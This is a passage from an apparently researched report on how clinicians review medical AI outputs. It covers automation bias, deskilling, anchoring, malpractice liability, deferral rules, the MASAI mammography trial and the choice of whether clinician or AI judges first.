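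Little direct evidence shows that clinicians miss errors because they lack time, and some evidence suggests otherwise. The physicians in the Qazi trial had plenty of time and still did worse with flawed recommendations. Finding an omission in a draft usually means going back to the record, so if effort were the main obstacle, physicians should miss omissions more often than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in Biro's study of AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error. That study had only four faulty drafts, so the comparison is rough. Lack of time probably matters most for long summaries and cited answers, which take longest to check fully.

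### Errors that are too rare to expect

Better AI also gives reviewers fewer errors to find. A clinician who reviews 50 outputs a day will see about one error a day if the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. If it is wrong in 0.1%, they will see one about every 20 working days.

Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals, as radar operators did, and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that several studies found people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. Operators of very reliable systems also tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked complacency mainly to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and found it in experts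 as well as novices.

That last finding may apply to clinics better than Mackworth's. Radiologists have to make a decision on every scan rather than watch a screen for a signal, but they do get interrupted. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending.

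A less reliable AI would not necessarily keep reviewers alert. In one experiment in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. So reliability may affect how much people trust a system without affecting how well they concentrate.

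Seeing an error seems to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* examined how people handled "silent" defects, which nothing on the screen revealed, after the AI agent had visibly failed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the participants were not clinicians reviewing patients' care. But if the effect is real, one memorable mistake won't keep a department careful for long.

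If a hospital's reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, they should miss more seeded errors late in a shift and long after the last known mistake, even when they have time to check. Asking them whether they are paying attention won't help much, because participants in the agent study were often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results didn't correct their confidence.

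### Losing the practice that hard cases need

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to the operators of automated industrial plants. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* recounts that automation leaves them two kinds of task, monitoring the system and taking over from it. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant on a normal day. But they had built and kept that skill by running the plant on normal days.

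The same thing could happen in a clinic where an AI drafts every patient's assessment and the doctor has to notice the one draft in fifty that is wrong. A doctor who has written thousands of assessments may notice when something doesn't fit, but may lose that ability after five years of approving drafts. A doctor who trained with the tool may never have developed it.

Loss of skill takes months or years to appear. Giving reviewers more time would not help much, because they would also get the case wrong without the AI. A hospital could detect the decline only if it had measured their unaided performance before introducing the tool. Staff who trained after the tool arrived might also do worse on unaided cases than earlier trainees did at the same stage, although other changes in training could explain that too.

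Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but it concerns industrial operators. How far it applies to clinicians depends on how much of the work the AI takes over. A radiologist who still examines every scan gets much more practice than a doctor who only edits AI drafts. Evidence on clinicians is still limited, though in one study endoscopists found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI came into routine use.

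### Anchoring and time pressure

Even a reviewer with the time, attention and skill to judge a case can give the AI's answer too much weight because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number or opinion one has already seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring separately from automation bias in an experiment with 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience.

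The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists make this estimate before genetic testing, because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers judged whether estimates were right or wrong using a threshold of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Participants first worked alone, then estimated the same images two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

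Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the times a participant was on the correct side of 25% when working alone but switched to the wrong side when the AI's prediction was also on that side. They measured anchoring by how far estimates moved towards the AI's number, whether or not they crossed 25%. Suppose the true figure is 20%, a pathologist estimates 20% alone, and the AI predicts 40%. If the pathologist then settles on 30%, that counts as both anchoring and automation bias. If the true figure is 50% and the pathologist moves from 50% to 60% because the AI predicted 70%, that counts only as anchoring.

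Participants made 38 harmful reversals in 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. Another 29 reversals went from wrong to right. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had already been wrong alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the higher rates in the experiments with planted errors. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had been right alone.

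For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a constant plus a weighted sum:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction

Participants therefore gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own estimate. This can be sensible if the two are independent and about equally good. The AI did improve accuracy overall, and without the countdown it reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The better evidence of bias is that participants also moved towards the AI's prediction when it was worse than their own estimate, although they moved less.

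The experiment had no group that estimated the images twice without AI. People often give different answers the second time, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. A participant whose second estimate was more accurate would also have moved closer to an accurate AI, even if they had ignored it. Both measures may therefore overstate the AI's influence.

Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. With only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, the increase could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that participants relied more on the AI when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number),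 their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. A 10-second countdown differs from a backlog of specimens, so the size of the effect in a real laboratory is uncertain.

More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to trust the review.

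Anchoring is hard to see in ordinary records. If the AI predicts 40% and the pathologist enters 30%, the pathologist appears to have corrected the AI, even if they would have entered 20% alone. To detect anchoring, a hospital needs estimates made without the AI for a sample of cases. It can then check whether the final numbers are closer to the AI's than the unaided estimates are, and whether they are closer still on busy days.

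### The legal risk of disagreeing

Some reviewers may think the AI is wrong and approve its output anyway. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested one possible reason, legal liability, in two mock-jury experiments published in NEJM AI in 2025. About 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about AI.

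The arms and results appear in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient's side, brain bleed | Sided with the patient's side, lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
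| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer, compared with using no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the share was about the same as with no AI.

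Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms removed the penalty for contradicting it in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the share who sided against the radiologist by less than 6 points. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic", and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That may be only part of the explanation. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, jurors were more lenient if they learned that its all-clear results were very rarely wrong. They may have inferred that the abnormality was hard to see.

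In both stories the AI's flag was correct and the radiologist's reading was wrong, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy. The known pressure is therefore to act on flags. This pressure could produce errors of commission, as in the thyroid case, but it doesn't explain why readers miss cancers the AI left unmarked. The Axios journalist Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Bernstein worries about "defensive medicine", where doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves.

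Reviewers who fear blame might order more follow-up tests without finding more disease. They might also overrule the AI's "normal" results more readily than its flags, even when both are equally accurate. The most direct check is to let reviewers record in confidence what they would have done if nobody could blame them. If that differs from what they did, it would suggest that incentives affected the decision, since a reviewer who was simply misled would stand by the original choice.

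The pressure also depends on how the radiologist works. In a follow-up experiment reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after reading the scan once, with the AI's flag already present. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had read the scan twice. Jurors seem to give radiologists some credit for visible care, even when they still miss the bleed.

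Advice about treatment produces a more complicated pattern. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated a US experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts have more influence than lay jurors. Participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, then gave a cancer patient a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy that harmed the patient. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

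| US laypeople's average rating | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient received the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Patient received a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

US laypeople rated the doctor 0.42 points higher for following the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave, and another 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose. A doctor who accepts a recommendation for standard care therefore benefits from both increases. If the AI recommends something unusual, accepting the advice earns only the first increase and rejecting it earns only the second, and ratings for the two choices were statistically equivalent. German physicians also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, so the pressure to accept it doesn't come only from lay juries.

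These experiments are fairly good evidence that the incentive exists, although reading a short story is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. They don't show that the incentive leads doctors to approve wrong outputs. To test that, a hospital would have to compare its reviewers' private opinions with their recorded decisions.

### Who should be liable

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

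Clinician review can shift responsibility from a tool's developer to the doctor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in an Alabama wrongful-death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The clause protected the developer whether or not a doctor could have caught the error. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted in the article argue that because people seem to control the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". But some reviewers do have real control over the outcome, such as a radiologist who has the image, enough time and the authority to disagree.

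The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to change who pays when clinical AI harms patients. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who covers the cost of a claim. In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require physicians to use, and AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data.

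The AMA, which represents the physicians a liability shield would protect, adopted policies in June 2026 to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Protecting physicians is compatible with keeping them in charge if they answer for their own carelessness but not for errors they had no realistic way to catch. A broad shield would give them authority over the AI without much responsibility for how they use it.

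The Federation of State Medical Boards took the opposite view in 2024. Its policy, which Ashoo quotes, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. There are good reasons to hold physicians liable. They have more incentive to check the AI's recommendation, and they are often the only people who know both the recommendation and the patient. A patient may also find it easier to show that a doctor was careless than to prove a fault in an opaque model.

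A shield could also make doctors defer to AI more. It would probably cover a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation, because they used the product as intended, but it might not cover one who overrides a correct recommendation, because the AI product didn't cause the injury. Accepting the output is already the safer choice in the mock-jury experiments, and a one-sided shield would make it even safer. To avoid this, the law would need to protect careful overrides as well as careful acceptances.

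Holding clinicians liable for missed errors can improve review only if they are able to catch those errors. Courts generally judge malpractice by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances, and a hospital can partly establish that with seeded errors. If careful reviewers with the usual time and information catch 90% of a certain kind of error, a doctor who missed one may well have been careless, but if they catch only 16%, the failure lies mainly with whoever sold the tool or designed the review.

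## Deciding which cases a clinician should judge

For each kind of case, a hospital can act on the AI's output alone, have a clinician judge the case without AI, or use both. This choice comes first in workflow redesign because clinicians have limited time and attention. The more they spend on cases the AI almost never gets wrong, the less they have for cases where they could help.

### The deferral rule

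Computer scientists call the problem of deciding which cases an AI should leave to a human expert "learning to defer". *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the basic rule that a case should go to the expert when the AI's expected error on that case is at least as high as the expert's. Even an AI that is better on average should therefore send the expert the cases where it is likely to do worse.

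The rule needs two adjustments before a hospital can use it. Some mistakes do more harm than others, and a clinician's time costs something. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, restate a rule that Chow published in 1970, which includes the cost of calling the expert. In plain terms, send the case to the clinician if

expected harm with the AI − expected harm with the clinician ≥ cost of the clinician's time

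To get the expected harm, multiply the probability of each possible mistake by the harm it does, and add up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed cancer counts as 20 points of harm, a false alarm counts as 1, and having a clinician read 1,000 scans counts as 50.

| 1,000 scans of each type | AI alone | Clinician alone | Harm with AI | Harm with clinician | Who should read them |
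| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 1 missed cancer, 10 false alarms | 1 missed cancer, 20 false alarms | 30 | 40 | AI |
| Dense tissue | 10 missed cancers, 20 false alarms | 4 missed cancers, 60 false alarms | 220 | 140 | Clinician |
| Scars from surgery | 3 missed cancers, 40 false alarms | 2 missed cancers, 30 false alarms | 100 | 70 | AI |

On dense tissue, the AI makes fewer mistakes than the clinician (30 against 64) but misses more cancers. Sending these scans to the clinician avoids 80 points of harm, which outweighs the 50 points of reading time. On scarred tissue, the clinician makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but this avoids only 30 points of harm, which is less than the 50 points of reading time. If the hospital counted a missed cancer as 100 points, the clinician should read the scarred scans too. The right division of work therefore depends partly on how bad the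 hospital judges each kind of mistake to be.

The error rates are hard to measure. A hospital needs many cases with known outcomes that its clinicians and the AI have judged separately, because a small sample can't reliably show a difference between one and two missed cancers per 1,000 scans. Software can also estimate the chance of error in individual cases. One common method trains one model to make the diagnosis and a second to predict whether the expert will be right, then uses the diagnosis from the first model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be correct. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the expert may have information the software lacks, such as what the patient said about a lump. The software then has to predict when that information would matter without having it.

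Google DeepMind (2023) built CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to defer to clinicians. On a large set of past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. But this was a simulation, so it assumed that clinicians would read the deferred cases exactly as they had in their normal work.

That assumption may be wrong. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the software deferred about 10% of all images, it deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. A clinician who receives the deferred cases therefore sees a very different mix of patients from the one on which the hospital measured that clinician's accuracy.

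Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether the mix affects people's judgement. They had 226 participants each sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. Participants whose images were mostly of one type were less accurate on that type than participants with a more balanced set. This may be because people expect a mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. The participants weren't clinicians, and the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. Earlier research on visual search, including in mammography, found instead that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Either way, a hospital should measure its clinicians' accuracy on the mix of cases it plans to send them.

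A hospital also needs to measure how well the AI and a clinician do together. It can't work this out from their separate error rates, because seeing the AI's output changes what the clinician does. In the NHS eye-tracking study, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked with it than without it.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The best evidence on dividing work this way comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the Swedish trial mentioned earlier. It randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in European screening. The procedure in the AI group appears in the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*:

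1. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, both in their worklist and on the screen with the images.
4. They first read the images without any marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they then turned on marks that showed suspicious areas.
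5. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
6. The radiologists made the final decision in every case, and could take difficult ones to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The results come from two later reports, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

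| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False-positive recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, mostly because over 90% of the women had one reader instead of two. The trial didn't measure how long the readings took, so the saving in hours may differ from 44%.

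The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. This outcome matters because a system could find more cancers at screening and still miss the dangerous ones. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient). The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these might never have caused harm, although none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

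Lång and colleagues also report results by risk score for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group. These results show why dividing the work saved so much reading.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If radiologists read 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, they spent about 610 hours on examinations scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers. A hospital applying the deferral rule would ask whether radiologists could do more good by spending those hours on other work. The MASAI researchers had a radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't show what would happen without one. Radiologists also had information that wasn't in the images, and they recalled 114 women with scores of 1 to 9 because of symptoms the women had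 reported.

The cut-off between one reader and two also depends on the software version. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of the AI gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The update was an improvement in that study, but a hospital that keeps the same cut-off after an update is using a different rule from the one it tested, so it should recheck the cut-off after each update.

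### What MASAI shows about independent judgement

In MASAI, the AI's score influenced the radiologists' judgement, as the researchers intended. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 before looking at the images already has a reason to expect a normal result. Lång and colleagues say they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high.

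The radiologists still often disagreed with the AI. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged as extra high risk, overruling about 400 flags, even though their instructions favoured recall. This is good evidence that experienced radiologists don't simply obey an AI's warnings. Whether they were right to overrule them depends on how many of those 400 or so women turned out to have cancer.

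There is less evidence about errors of omission. If a radiologist missed a visible cancer because the score was low, it would show up later as an interval cancer, as would cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. Interval cancers didn't increase, so any such errors probably didn't outweigh the benefits. But the trial can't show how often these errors happened, and it didn't include seeded errors to measure how many the radiologists would catch.

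MASAI also changed the number of readers and gave them a risk score and marks on the images, all at once, so it can't show which change led to the detection of 76 extra cancers. The radiologists saw the risk score before they looked at the images, and the marks afterwards, so the trial also doesn't settle whether the radiologist or the AI should judge first.

Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and all of them worked at one centre. They had learned to read mammograms without this AI. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much. A department that copies MASAI with less experienced readers, or runs it for ten years, can't assume it will get the same results.

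MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, but the ScreenTrustCAD trial compared AI alone with standard reading by two radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), so it was about as good as the radiologists at finding them. Before leaving the radiologists out, a hospital would also need to know how many false alarms the AI raised.

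### Screening with no specialist review

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, already works without a specialist reviewing the images. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. The software analyses retinal photographs taken in a primary care clinic and identifies the patients who should see a specialist. In the main trial of 900 participants, it detected 87.2% of people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

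"Autonomous" has a narrow meaning here. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no physician reviews the images at the point of care, but the software only refers patients and doesn't give a final diagnosis. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients have the disease. At the accuracy measured in the trial, the software would refer about 174 of them, along with about 74 healthy people. Specialists would examine 248 patients instead of 1,000 and could correct the false alarms. Nobody would check the other 752, 26 of whom have the disease, until at least their next screening.

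Whether that is acceptable depends on the care patients would actually get without the autonomous tool. A specialist might have found most of those 26, but only if the patients had gone to see one. In the ACCESS trial, all of the young people with diabetes who were offered an autonomous AI exam during their clinic visit completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those who got a conventional referral and education. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that among participants with abnormal results, 64% in the AI group followed up with an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the control group. If only 22% of patients turn up, even a perfect specialist will miss most of the disease.

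This example strongly supports autonomous AI, but few medical decisions share all the conditions that favour it here. The software answers one narrow question from a standard photograph, and its only action is to refer someone to a specialist. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement.

Leaving the clinician out has another drawback. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous retinopathy tools make screening faster and more accessible but lose the continual feedback that clinicians would provide. If a clinic gets a new camera and the software starts missing disease, no clinician is reading the images and able to notice, so the clinic has to check for such problems deliberately.

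### The argument that review makes a better AI worse

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA in August 2026 that clinician review will soon do more harm than good in parts of medicine. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work will probably make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their essay.

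The trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, is an early example. Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 2-point gain could easily be chance, since the confidence interval ran from −4 to 8 points. The model's lead over physicians working without it was also uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues ran the trial in late 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

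Emanuel and colleagues cite newer comparisons:

- OpenAI's o3 model named the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases.
- A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
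- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians who judged Google's AMIE system rated its history-taking favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians.

These results make it hard to argue that physicians are generally better than AI at diagnosis from written cases. But they compare AI with physicians working without it, so they don't show what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. The main evidence on that is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.

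Clinicians with AI can do better than clinicians alone and still do worse than the AI alone, which is roughly what happened in the Goh trial. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 87 of which compared clinicians working with and without AI. Results were better with AI in 76 of the 87. But only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison also reported how the AI did by itself, so the other 31 can't show whether the clinician improved on the AI's answer.

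Emanuel and colleagues suggest two reasons why review might do harm. People often override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Physicians may also lose their skills as they rely on AI. The lung pathology study fits the first explanation because reviewers made more errors by overriding correct outputs than by missing the AI's mistakes. Whether review adds errors overall depends on the balance between these two kinds of error.

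The argument is sound for tasks where the AI is better on nearly every kind of case, but a higher average score alone doesn't justify removing clinicians. In the invented example above, the AI made fewer mistakes in total, but the clinician was the better choice for dense tissue. MASAI also suggests that radiologists can add something to a good AI, because they rejected most of its strongest warnings and the number of false positives barely changed.

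Emanuel and colleagues also compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone played better than the best human-computer teams. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a clinical AI has only what someone has recorded. The record may not show, for example, that the patient stopped taking their tablets a month ago.

They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies still found physicians as good as AI or better. Two of them also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That isn't a reason to dismiss the data, but a hospital should want to see the result in its own patients before acting on it.

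### Testing AI without relying on the clinician

Nicholson Price's proposal would provide some of that evidence. According to The Regulatory Review, Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how AI systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, including in places with little medical expertise. Once a product is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its outputs.

The test would show how much a system depends on people correcting it. If developers test only the AI and clinician together, a good result could come from a good AI or from careful experts who caught its errors. A rural clinic with one overworked doctor needs to know which, because it doesn't have the same experts. The test would also give hospitals the AI's own error rate, which is half of what they need for the deferral rule.

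Audits can find a kind of error that individual review tends to miss. Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's environment. A doctor at one of those other hospitals who sees one wrong answer may think it's an ordinary mistake, but an auditor who compares a few hundred answers with the correct diagnoses can see that the tool doesn't work there.

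Audits don't need huge samples to find a common problem. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Finding rare but serious errors takes much larger samples, or samples that focus on high-risk patients. An audit also finds errors only after they have reached patients, so it can replace review only where the AI is already safe enough to run alone. Audits also require staff, and Price notes that many smaller hospitals don't have the staff to test AI locally, which is why the job falls to their clinicians.

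### Decisions that need a clinician

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two of the Goh trial's researchers, think some decisions should stay with clinicians however accurate AI becomes. In an October 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks and focus their argument on what happens after the diagnosis.

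Parsons and Rodman argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, a choice with no single correct answer. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may differ from the patient being treated. A frail patient with three other illnesses may reasonably decline a treatment that the guidelines recommend. Parsons and Rodman say that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

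The deferral rule is limited because a hospital can't compare the expected harm of two decisions without deciding what counts as harm and how much. Most people would roughly agree on how bad a missed cancer is. But whether it is better to live longer or to avoid months of side effects depends on the patient, so an average error rate for "treatment decisions" may not mean much.

Still, some treatment decisions have a clear goal. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. These patients reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Once a patient and doctor have agreed on the target, it's hard to see why the doctor must approve each adjustment, provided the software stays within safe limits and alerts someone if it can't do so. Parsons and Rodman's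 argument is much stronger for choosing the target than for adjusting treatment to reach it.

Accountability also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Parsons and Rodman think that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently. This is plausible, but the mock-jury experiments suggest that fear of blame can also push doctors towards whatever the AI recommends. They partly deal with this by adding that accountability is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision", which a doctor who approves a treatment plan after a forty-second glance doesn't do.

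Price and Parsons and Rodman disagree less than they appear to. A hospital could let an AI screen retinal photographs without review, audit a random sample of them, and still have an eye specialist and the patient decide together what to do about any disease it finds. Cases are harder when one output combines a diagnosis with a recommended treatment, as when a chatbot names a condition and suggests a drug. The hospital could accept the diagnosis based on the AI's record, but the clinician would still have to ask the patient about the drug.

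## Choosing whether the clinician or the AI judges first

When a clinician and an AI both judge a case, the hospital has to decide which goes first and what each is shown of the other's answer. The usual argument for having the clinician go first is that it keeps their judgement independent, which matters because a second opinion is most useful when it comes from a source that makes different mistakes.

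### What independence is worth

Suppose a clinician misses 20% of cancers and an AI misses 10%, and a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 2% of cancers go undetected (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02).

If they tend to miss the same cancers, the share is higher. For miss rates *a* and *b* and a correlation *r* between the misses, the share that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

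With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, or 8%.

Out of 100 cancers, the AI misses 10. A clinician whose errors are independent of the AI's finds 8 of those 10, while one whose errors are correlated with the AI's finds only 2. Four times as many cancers therefore go undetected, even though the clinician and the AI are each as accurate in both cases. At a correlation of about 0.67, the clinician would find none of the cancers that the AI misses.

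The calculation assumes that the right answer wins every disagreement, which is optimistic. If their misses are independent, the clinician and the AI disagree about 26 of the 100 cancers, with the AI right about 18 and the clinician about 8. A clinician who never changes their mind still misses 20 cancers, while one who always defers to the AI misses 10, the same as the AI alone. To do better than the AI alone, the clinician has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (about 69%) correctly. Independence gives the clinician more chances to catch errors, but they still have to recognise which judgement is right.

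Misses can be correlated because some cases are hard for everyone, as in the lung pathology study, and changing the order doesn't help with those. They can also be correlated because whoever judges second copies whoever judged first, and the hospital can reduce that copying.

### Four possible orders

| Order | What happens | Clinician's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI first | The clinician sees the AI's answer before or while examining the case. | Shortest if the clinician only glances at the case, but a full check saves little |
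| Clinician first | The clinician records an answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. | A full assessment, plus time to record it and reconsider disagreements |
| Parallel | Both answer without seeing the other's answer, and software then sets out the differences. | A full assessment, plus time to read the differences, but little extra where the two agree |
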